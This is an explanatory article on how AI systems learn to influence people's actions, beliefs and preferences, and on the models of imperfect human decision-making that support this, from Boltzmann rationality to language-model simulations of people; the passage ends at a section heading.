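# How AI systems learn to influence people, and how they model imperfect human decisions

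## What it means for an AI system to influence someone

An AI system influences a person when its actions change what that person does, intends, believes or prefers. Robots that work beside people, self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers, programs that advise on decisions, and chatbots can all influence people in this way. Some systems are designed to influence people, and others learn to do so from records of past interactions. In both cases, predicting the effect requires a model of the person that allows for imperfect decisions.

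In a simple case of influence, a robot and a human partner share a kitchen in a video game, and a pot of soup is ready to serve. The partner is better placed to deliver it but is busy with an onion. The robot sets a plate down beside the partner and goes to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner drops the onion, picks up the plate and serves the soup. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) reports this behaviour in a program that had learned from games between people, none of which contained the manoeuvre.

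The plate changed the partner's next action and perhaps nothing else. A minute later, with no plate at hand, the partner may go for the onions first again. Hong and colleagues distinguish this from changing a person's strategy, which is the plan or habit behind their current actions. In their example, a robot blocks the partner's way whenever the partner heads for the onions. Eventually the partner may give up on onions and fetch tomatoes from then on, even when the path is clear. A robot that detects this switch can stop blocking and return to cooking.

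An AI system can influence what someone does without changing their goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a robot that guides a person towards situations where people with different goals would act differently. For example, pancakes and muffins begin with much the same batter, so watching someone mix it reveals little about which they are making. The robot tries to bring about a step where the two recipes differ. The method assumes that the person keeps the same goal throughout.

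An AI system can also change a person's beliefs. Someone who steers a robot arm for the first time tends to underestimate its inertia, and corrects this belief by watching the arm lag behind. The robot's movements therefore shape what the person learns. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) used this to have a robot arm move in ways that taught participants to control it better.

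Changes of preference are harder to judge, because the preferences used to judge them also change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would at first want the system never to show him conspiracy material, but after being influenced he would want it always to do so. The partner with the plate can look at the score and agree that serving the soup was a good idea, but Bob's later approval is a product of the influence.

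### The kitchen and the vocabulary of learning

The kitchen is a simplified version of the commercial game *Overcooked*. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced it in 2019, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, because they needed a game in which coordination was difficult. Two players move around a tiled grid. At each time step, a player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the player. The players put three onions in a pot to cook for 20 time steps. A player then fetches a dish, puts the soup in it and carries it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. The aim is to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out. Hong and colleagues added tomatoes as a second ingredient. Some floor plans give each player an advantage at a different job, and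 one divides the work so that neither player can serve a soup alone.

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind the plate, describes such a game with a few standard terms, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: where the players stand, what they hold, what is in the pots. An *action* is one of the six moves. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The *reward* is the number that training tries to make as large as possible over time, here the points for soup. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $r_t$ that arrives after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t r_t$. The *Q-value* is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy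 from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

An example with invented numbers shows how this formula can lead the robot to leave a plate on a counter. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and only the soup now in the pot counts. Serving it alone takes the robot 30 steps, so the Q-value is $20 \times 0.99^{30}$, or about 14.8. If the robot leaves a plate and the partner takes it, the soup is served after 10 steps, for a value of about 18.1. If the partner ignores the plate, the robot has to come back for it and serves after 40 steps, for about 13.4. If the partner takes the plate seven times in ten, leaving it has a Q-value of about 16.7, which is better than serving alone. Leaving it becomes the worse action if the partner takes it less than three times in ten. The reward and the partner's habits are enough to make the robot influence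 its partner, without anyone programming it to.

A program can learn Q-values by trial and error. In *online* learning, it acts, observes the next state and the reward, adjusts its policy, and repeats. Levine and colleagues point out that this is expensive in fields such as robotics and education, and dangerous in driving or health care. When the program interacts with a person, its trials are attempts to influence that person, and the early ones use a policy that has learned almost nothing. *Offline* reinforcement learning avoids this by training on a fixed set of recorded interactions, with no new trials.

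Offline reinforcement learning differs from *behaviour cloning*, which also works from records but only trains a program to copy the actions in them. *CoupVisor* (2026), a paper on a decision aid for the bluffing game Coup, points out that cloning does not use rewards. A program that clones mediocre cooks will cook as they do. Offline reinforcement learning can do better than the people in the record, but it may also choose actions they never tried, for which its Q-values are guesses. This problem is called *distribution shift*.

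### How people fall short

A choice is *suboptimal* for a goal when another choice would serve that goal better. The reason a person chooses suboptimally matters a great deal to anyone building a model of that person.

Random errors have no consistent direction. A cook who means to go left might press right by mistake, then press left on the next try. Over many moves these slips roughly even out, so a model can treat them as noise around the best choice.

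A consistent bias skews a person's choices in the same way each time, even when they have all the facts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay. Offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31, they compare $100/31 \approx 3.23$ with $110/32 \approx 3.44$ and choose to wait. On day 30, they compare 100 with $110/2 = 55$ and take the \$100. The discount factor $\gamma$ cannot produce this reversal, because an extra day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion no matter when that day comes.

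People can also be short-sighted in how they move. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), Dragan describes people who take a mug from a robot with whatever grip is most comfortable, and then have to twist an arm or change grip to put it on a shelf. Because this bias is predictable, the robot can influence the person's next action by holding the mug out so that the comfortable grip is also a good one for the shelf.

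People with missing or wrong information make mistakes even when their reasoning is sound. Someone may walk across town to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. People's intuitions about motion are also often wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) cites a classic finding that people's judgements about projectiles are closer to Aristotelian impetus theory than to Newton's physics. The paper's method estimates the physics a game's player seems to have in mind. This imagined physics explained players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the program could then work out what players were trying to do and help them.

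These causes can produce the same behavior. Suppose that tomato soup earns double and the partner picks up an onion. The partner may have slipped, may always grab whatever is nearest, or may never have heard about the bonus. A robot can ignore a slip, and it can deal with the habit by moving the tomatoes closer, but a partner who has not heard about the bonus mostly needs to be told. Evans and colleagues warn against treating every error as random noise. They give the example of a smoker who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model that allows only for random error may predict very accurately whether the smoker will smoke tomorrow and still infer the wrong values.

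### Two definitions of influence

Under the broad definition, influence is any change in a person's actions, intentions, beliefs or preferences that an AI system causes. This covers the plate, the blocked onions, the robot arm and Bob, as well as effects that people would be unlikely to complain about. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser that drew on participants' personal context changed their decisions. Participants reported feeling more influenced, but the study detected no change in how they rated the adviser.

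The broad definition doesn't specify a baseline. Saying that something caused a change means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and there are several ways to define "otherwise". One is to remove the robot and see whether the person behaves differently, though in a two-player kitchen this changes the task itself. Another is to measure how far the person departs from some normal course. The definition also doesn't take into account purpose or the size of the change, so a pedestrian who steps around a stalled delivery robot counts as much as Bob does.

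Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, reject such measures because not every departure from normal behaviour is meaningful. Under their narrower definition, a new robot policy is influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's initial policy and the person interacting with it departs from their own baseline policy. For example, an autonomous car that makes a speeding driver slow down by merging in front of them meets this definition if the car's reward includes safe speeds.

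This definition is useful for an engineer who wants to optimise influence, but risky for anyone who has to judge a system. It omits every effect that does not raise the robot's reward. It therefore excludes a plate that merely confuses the partner, a recommender that shifts its users' opinions without gaining a click, and any change of belief that has not yet shown up in behaviour. The robot's reward can also conflict with the person's goals. In one of Sagheb and colleagues' own driving experiments, the car earned reward for slowing the human driver down, while the driver earned points for making progress.

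The formal definition is odd in two other ways. First, it doesn't require one of its conditions to cause the other, so a car that improves its own driving and happens to startle someone would satisfy both. The paper's introduction makes clear that the change in the person is meant to produce the gain. Second, the definition refers to the person's policy, which is a rule for responding to situations. If the partner's rule was always "take the nearest useful object", the plate changed the partner's action but not the rule, so on a strict reading there was no influence. The paper's looser description refers to the person's behaviour instead, and would count the plate as influence.

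The broad definition seems the better starting point for oversight, since side effects that don't benefit the system can still harm people. Under either definition, an influence may or may not be manipulative, depending on whether it bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason.

### From drivers who know what they want to partners who do not

Much of this work goes back to a paper on driving. Autonomous cars had treated other cars as moving obstacles to keep clear of, which made them timid: they could wait a very long time for a gap on a motorway. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car plan around the driver's reaction instead. They first estimated a reward function for human drivers from examples of driving, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The model driver then takes the car's plan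 as fixed and picks the best reply to it. Dragan, a co-author, writes the two steps as

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

where $x^0$ is the starting state, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the action sequences of the robot car and the human, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ their total rewards. The car carries out the first action of its plan, looks at what the driver did, and plans again. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game.

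The car's planned behaviour looks like signalling, although nobody wrote rules for it. The car merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. In a driving simulator with human participants, it earned significantly more reward than a car that treated people as obstacles. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) later assumed only that the driver is "(noisily) optimal", and had the car estimate the person's driving style during the encounter.

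It is reasonable to treat a driver as a near-optimal planner, because drivers know where they are going and can easily tell when a car is edging into their lane. In a competitive game, the assumption is safe even when it is false. Carroll, Shah and colleagues give a small example in which the program chooses a move that would earn 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 because the opponent blunders. The same assumption is unsafe in a cooperative game. In their cooperative example, the program chooses the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner plays badly and both get 1, the worst possible result.

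In their kitchen example, the human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, and the robot faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the floor plan, the best division of labour is for the human to turn round and add the onion while the robot serves, but the human is plainly about to pick up a plate. A robot that assumes its partner acts optimally still expects the human to turn round, so it heads for its own plates and the pot stays unfilled.

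A person's misunderstanding of the task makes prediction harder, because the person repeats the same error. For example, a partner who does not know that tomato soup earns double may keep choosing onions. A robot that models this partner as maximising the true score will predict tomatoes, so it will have no reason to steer the partner towards them. Adding random error to the model does not help much. If the model assumes a one-in-ten chance of a slip on each choice, it gives five onions in a row a probability of one in 100,000, and it still gives tomatoes a 90% chance on the sixth choice.

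The driving framework could handle this particular case, because it already allows the person's reward to differ from the robot's. If the designer gives the model of the partner a reward that values all soups equally, it will predict the partner's use of onions. But the designer would have to know which misunderstanding the partner has. Hong and colleagues argue that people have too many biases for anyone to write a rule for each, which is why their method learns from records of how people actually play.

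## Choosing and fitting a model of how people decide

Hong and colleagues had records of games between people to learn from. Many designers have no such records when they start, because the robot or the game is new. But they usually know what the person is trying to achieve, and some human models require little more than that. A designer can assume that people come close to the best choice, or add a bias that psychologists have measured elsewhere. Since 2025, designers have also been able to use a language model trained on millions of other people's choices.

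| Human model | What it needs | What it captures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The reward, and one number to set | Random slips, which are rarer when they cost more | Treats a habit as a run of unrelated accidents |
| Model of a named bias | The reward, and enough choices to fit a few numbers | One consistent error, such as impatience | Misses other errors, and may not carry over to a new setting |
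| Behaviour cloning | Records of people doing the same task | Whatever is common in the records | Guesses in situations outside the records, and does not adapt |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | The reward, a simulator, and a few minutes of watching the person | The habits of one individual | Expects people to be close to optimal |
| Language model as a simulated person | A description of the task in words, and sometimes past choices | Average choices across many tasks | Often chooses too well, or learns in a different way from people |

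### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality is the usual starting point. It assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often and that their errors are independent of one another. For a single choice between options with rewards $R_1, R_2, \dots$, the probability of option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}$$

$\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

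*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows what this formula misses with the example of a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that routes A, B and C are worth 2, 3 and 1 to the walker and that $\beta$ is 1. The exponentials are about 7.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 30.2, gives probabilities of about 0.25 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.09 for C. The walker then takes A four days in a row, which has a chance of about one in 280 under the model. The model's probabilities are the same on the fifth morning, so B is still the most likely route.

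The reason lies in how the model treats sequences. Over a longer task, Boltzmann rationality assigns a probability to each whole sequence of states and actions, or *trajectory* $\tau$:

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

Laidlaw and Dragan point out that a single fixed policy, known as the maximum-entropy policy, produces exactly this distribution. A fixed policy depends only on the current state. If $h_t$ stands for everything the person did before step $t$, the prediction for the next action is

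$$p(a_t \mid h_t, s_t) = \pi_{\text{MaxEnt}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The history $h_t$ appears on the left and has dropped out on the right.

Refitting $\beta$ doesn't help. The value that best fits four days of taking route A is zero, because A's reward of 2 is exactly the average for the three routes. With $\beta$ at zero, the model predicts random choices and gives A a probability of one third. Refitting the rewards would make A the most likely choice, but only by assuming that the walker likes A best. That may be true, or the walker may have learned route A in the first week and never looked at a map. The difference matters for any system that infers people's goals by running a human model in reverse.

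Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed letting $\beta$ vary with the state, so that a model could predict more mistakes in a cramped corner than in an open aisle. The idea is sensible but almost untested. Lerner recovered known parameters in a small simulated grid but did not run the planned experiments on human play. Such a model would still not account for the person's earlier actions.

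Boltzmann rationality remains popular because it has few requirements. A designer can apply it to a new environment by specifying the new reward. Laidlaw and Dragan cite systems that used it to help a person reach an unknown goal, with no data beyond the person's actions during that task.

### Adding a bias with a name

Many models of a named bias keep the exponential rule and change the values that go into it. A model of hyperbolic discounting, for example, puts in the discounted rewards. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of learning from feedback, puts in a running estimate $V$ of what an option is worth. After each outcome $r$, the estimate moves part of the way towards it:

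$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a reward of 1, then falls to about 0.38 if the next reward is 0. Someone with a high learning rate will drop a good option after one unlucky result, and the model captures that tendency with a single fitted number. It needs far less data than behaviour cloning. It also helps in working out what to do about the error, which a cloned model does not.

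The designer has to pick the right bias, though, and the right bias depends on the setting. Prospect theory, probably the best-known account of how people choose between gambles, says they give rare events too much weight. It describes people who read the odds before making a single choice. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 people learn the odds for themselves over 100 repeated choices. In one task, option A always paid nothing, while option B paid 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. Option B loses a tenth of a point on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time. When the numbers were reversed, so that B usually lost 1 and occasionally won 10, they chose it only 28% of the time, although it was now the better option. Both results suggest that people gave the rare event too little weight, the opposite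 of what prospect theory predicts. A model of people who are told the odds may therefore get the direction of the bias wrong, as well as its size, for people who learn the odds by trial.

A fitted model can predict poorly when the task changes even slightly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fitted a learning model to a gambling task with two options and then tested it on a similar task with three. They scored it by *negative log-likelihood*, which is the average, over all choices, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.98, and guessing evenly among three options would score about 1.10.

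### Copying recorded play

Behaviour cloning needs no reward or theory of bias, but it does need records of people doing the task itself. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between people on each of five kitchen floor plans. They trained two networks on separate sets of these games to predict a player's next action from a hand-designed summary of the situation. One served as a practice partner during training, and the other stood in for an unseen human at test time.

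Some clones got stuck, repeatedly walking into each other, until Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a stuck player take a random action. On three floor plans, most pairs of clones scored about as well as an average human pair, but on the other two they did much worse. A clone also plays the same way from start to finish, whereas real people noticed when a program kept delivering soup by the same path and learned to keep out of its way.

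Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether such a crude model was still useful. The standard alternative was *self-play*, in which a program practises with copies of itself and needs no human data. They also tried population-based training, in which a varied group of programs practise with one another. A program trained either way learns to play with partners like those it practised with, so those partners serve as a kind of human model. The researchers compared these programs with one that first trained in self-play and then gradually switched to practising with the clone.

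In simulation, the self-play programs did extremely well with copies of themselves. With the stand-in human, they struggled to score as well as a clone did, while the program that had practised with a clone did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five floor plans with one type of program. Overall, the clone-trained program scored significantly higher than either alternative. It led on three floor plans and was roughly level with the better alternative on the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people adapt to a difficult partner.

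In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play programs used only the top pot. A program would stand waiting for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was busy filling the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the programs acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

A clone is more erratic than a self-play partner, so the gain may come simply from preparing the program for a wider range of situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because population-based training should have given the same benefit and did not, but they don't rule it out. Their planning experiments also show that a wrong model can do harm. A program that planned around one clone got stuck in loops when it was paired with the other.

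### A distribution over policies

The walker's habit shows up in the predictions once the model treats the person as choosing a policy and keeping to it. Suppose the walker has one of three habits, one for each route, and that the three start with the Boltzmann weights of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. Someone with the A habit takes A on 90% of days and each of the other routes on 5%, and likewise for B and C. Before anyone has watched the walker, the chance of seeing A is

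$$0.245 \times 0.90 + 0.755 \times 0.05 \approx 0.258$$

After one sighting of A, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the A habit to $0.245 \times 0.90 / 0.258$, or about 0.854. The prediction that the walker will take A the next day becomes

$$0.854 \times 0.90 + 0.146 \times 0.05 \approx 0.78$$

A second sighting brings it to 0.89, close to its ceiling of 0.90.

Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution does the same with every possible policy in place of three habits. It applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

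$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to earn. A policy for the kitchen sets the probability of six actions in every state the game can reach, so nobody could list them all.

Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes in the state $s$ and a list of random numbers $z$, and puts out a probability for each action. Each $z$ fixes one complete policy, in effect one simulated person with their own habits, and drawing a new $z$ produces a new person. For the kitchen, the list held 1,000 numbers. Training adjusts the network to maximise

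$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta J(\pi)\big] + \mathcal{H}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$, the entropy, measures how varied the policies are. The simulated people should earn high rewards, and should do so in as many different ways as possible.

Reinforcement learning can raise the first term, but the entropy of such a network is too hard to compute. Laidlaw and Dragan avoid computing it by training a second network to distinguish the simulated people from policies drawn at random. The first network scores better the harder they are to tell apart. The random policies nearly always take the same action in the same state, which builds in the assumption that people have habits. None of these steps uses human data, but they require a known reward and a working simulator.

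During play, the program has to infer which simulated people resemble the real one. Laidlaw and Dragan tried updating a probability distribution over $z$ after every action, but found this slow and not very accurate. Their better method was to draw 50,000 simulated people, have each play a game, and train a sequence model to predict the next action from everything that came before. The trained model can then use a person's first few moves to predict later ones without computing the distribution over $z$.

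They tested the predictions on three floor plans, using games of about three minutes each that Carroll and colleagues had recorded. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play model did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted nearly as well as a behaviour cloning model, even though the behaviour cloning model had trained on other human games in the same kitchens and the policy distribution used data only from the game in progress.

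That comparison makes the policy distribution look slightly better than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model can score well by predicting that the player will do nothing. With those actions removed, Boltzmann rationality improved but remained behind the other two, and the policy distribution predicted the right action slightly less often than the clone. Laidlaw and Dragan also tried a version with no information about the reward, which seemed to rival the best models until they removed the "stay" actions.

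For collaboration, Laidlaw and Dragan trained programs to work with each kind of human model, then paired them with a cloned stand-in for a human rather than with live people. Programs trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, and approached the performance of programs trained with a clone. A program that could remember its partner's earlier moves did only about as well as one that could not. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that programs with memory may be harder to train. Until someone trains one that does better, the gain seems to come more from practising with varied partners than from learning one partner's habits. Much the same doubt applies to the clone-trained programs.

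The policy distribution also assumes that people do fairly well at the task. A partner who doesn't know that tomato soup earns double will follow a policy that earns far less than the best one. The model initially gives such policies very little weight, and the network may hardly represent them.

### Language models as simulated people

Designers can also describe a situation to a language model and ask what a person would do, sometimes giving it information about a particular individual. *The AI interviewer* (2026) describes how Park and colleagues built over 1,000 simulated people from interviews with real ones. The simulations matched the real people's answers to a large social survey nearly as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. This accuracy on survey questions may not extend to predicting how a robot's partner learns a new task through trial and error.

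Binz and colleagues tried to capture that kind of behaviour with Centaur, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants, and trained the model to predict each choice from the session up to that point. Training added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's and took about five days on one processor.

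For participants whose data it had not been trained on, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the unmodified Llama and 0.56 for established cognitive models. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with about 0.57 for the cognitive models. It beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that Binz and colleagues compared. On the three-option gambling task where the learning model had scored 0.98, Centaur scored 0.42, even though its training data included no three-option gambling task. On logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data, it scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92.

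The comparison puts the cognitive models at a greater disadvantage than usual. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such models to each individual, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for everyone.

Namazova and colleagues' main objection concerns how Centaur behaves when it simulates a person. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes all of that person's real choices so far, but in a simulation it has to continue from its own choices. Suppose a task has two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap without warning after 50 rounds. A model that repeats the last choice will predict an adaptable person well, missing only the rounds where they switch. In a simulation, the same model will keep picking one option long after the swap has made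 it the worse one.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task. It predicted the choices well, though these came from a simulated learner, not people. When it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The unmodified Llama predicted less well but switched more like the simulated learner. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players work out a hidden rule that changes occasionally, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

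Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, and reported better results. On a gambling task that gives players either one or six free choices, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more choices left. The two groups measured different things, and a player can earn a human-like total without making human-like choices. Namazova and colleagues' test is more relevant to anyone who wants a simulated partner, because during training the partner has to play thousands of rounds with no real person's choices to guide it.

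Other critics doubt that Centaur's success reveals much about how people think. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of a well-known learning task, without training them on human choices. These models matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur does. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur is fundamentally weak at understanding instructions. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) reports that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when experimenters make simple changes to a task or give absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) says Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

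Whether a model thinks like a person matters in practice for a system that influences people, because such a system creates situations that were rare or absent in the records used to fit the model. A good fit to those records is weak evidence about what people will do in the new situations. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. Accurate prediction is evidence only of the first. To test whether someone made a choice because they dislike losses, for example, a researcher could present the same outcomes as gains and see whether the choice changes.

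Language models without Centaur's special training differ from people in ways that averages can hide. Horowitz and Plonsky gave their gambling tasks to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash as well as to people. Like people, the models underweighted rare events, and their overall totals looked roughly human. But from one round to the next, the models mostly picked whichever option had paid more in the previous round. This rule matched between 78% and 91% of their choices on average, depending on the model and how it received its history, compared with 67% of people's choices. Unlike any of the models, people were also more likely to switch after a surprise, even when it confirmed that their last choice was right. After a rare 10-point loss on option B, people who had just avoided B chose it next 58% of the time, compared with 48% after an ordinary round.

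Language models can also be too good at a task to stand in for people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard tests. In a card game with two good decks and two bad ones, all five models beat the human players. In a betting game, people staked more as the odds improved, while the models changed their stakes much less, and two of them bet around 90% of what they had whatever the odds.

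A similar gap appears in strategic games. In the 11-20 money request game, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) found that nearly all the advanced approaches it tested failed to reproduce the spread of people's requests.

Horowitz and Plonsky, and Li and colleagues, tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are far more capable, but they aren't necessarily better stand-ins for people. A more capable model may play closer to the optimum, which would make it worse at simulating a partner who makes mistakes.

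Perhaps the most convincing use of Centaur so far is helping researchers build simpler models. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not. In all of these, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and this one-line model fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

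### Checking a model before relying on it

A model should first be tested on people whose data were not used to fit it. Splitting the data at random by individual moves is not enough, because the same player's habits then appear in both the fitting and test sets. Binz and colleagues split theirs by participant and held out one in ten. The held-out participants still came from the same pool as the rest, though, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean heavily towards Western, educated and wealthy populations.

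The model should also be tested on tasks it was not fitted to, since both the learning model and Centaur did worse on some of these. For a system meant to influence people, the most important new task is one in which people interact with the system itself. Records of two people cooking together don't show how either would respond to a robot. Carroll and colleagues therefore also tested their models on games between people and programs, where the clones still predicted people's moves reasonably well and the self-play models did not.

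Average scores can hide whether the same players keep making the same error. Suppose that players go to the wrong counter on 20% of visits. If these are random slips, a player will get two visits in a row wrong 4% of the time. If instead a fifth of the players always go to the wrong counter and the rest never do, two wrong visits in a row will occur 20% of the time. A Boltzmann model can match the overall error rate in both cases, but it describes only the first correctly. A designer can detect the difference by letting the model play alone and comparing how often it repeats an error with how often the recorded players do. In the second case, a robot that relies on the average will guard against a mistake that most of its partners never make, and do too little for those who always make it.

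## Inferring what people want from flawed choices

A human model predicts what someone will do from what they want. A robot in a kitchen often has the opposite problem: it can detect that its partner has picked up an onion, and has to work out which dish the partner is making. Designers handle this by running the human model in reverse with Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ is one possible set of preferences and $a$ is what the person did, then

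$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The prior $P(\theta)$ is how likely the preferences $\theta$ seemed before the person acted. The human model gives $P(a \mid \theta)$, the chance that someone with those preferences would take action $a$. Any error in this model therefore carries over into the estimate of what the person wants, and a system that acts on that estimate may steer people towards things they do not want.

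### A doughnut on the way to a salad

Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of each lunch by one plus the number of steps to reach it. A doughnut worth 6 is three steps down a road, and a salad worth 10 is five steps down the same road.

| Steps walked | Value of the doughnut | Value of the salad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| 1 | 6/3 = 2.00 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
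| 2 | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| 3 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

The walker sets out for the salad but values the two lunches equally after one step. Beside the doughnut shop, the salad is worth 3.33 to the walker and the doughnut is worth 6, so the walker eats a doughnut and will do the same tomorrow.

An observer with no model of this bias sees a person who keeps buying doughnuts. Suppose the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ and initially thinks it equally likely that the doughnut is worth 1 more to the walker than the salad or 1 less. Under this assumption, the probability of a doughnut lunch is 73% in the first case and 27% in the second, so each doughnut multiplies the odds on the first by 2.7. After three doughnut lunches the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the first case, which is wrong, and after ten they are about 22,000 to 1. An assistant that relied on this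 estimate would plan routes past the doughnut shop.

From a single lunch, an observer who models the bias draws a different conclusion. Let $D$ be the value of the doughnut and $S$ the value of the salad. The walker set out for the salad, so $S/6 > D/4$, which means the salad is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the doughnut. The walker then gave in at the shop, so $D > S/3$, which means the salad is worth less than 3 times as much. An assistant could use this to suggest another road, or offer to order the salad before the walker leaves.

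The second observer has to know that the walker set out for the salad. In the version that Evans and colleagues designed, the observer can infer this from the route, because an identical doughnut shop stands slightly nearer in another direction and anyone who wanted a doughnut from the start would have gone there. Their program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting, and computes how well each explains the route. These include "naive" walkers, who do not foresee that they will give in, and "sophisticated" walkers, who do and may take a longer road to avoid the shop. Given three walks, two ending in doughnuts and one taking the long road to a vegetarian café, the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that did not model giving in to temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

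Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard, but it only partly supports them. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to be strong evidence. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of a single walk and scored temptation highest, but they had already seen two earlier walks that suggested the person liked the café. People who hadn't seen those walks favoured other explanations, such as that the person didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open.

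### Why more data cannot settle the matter

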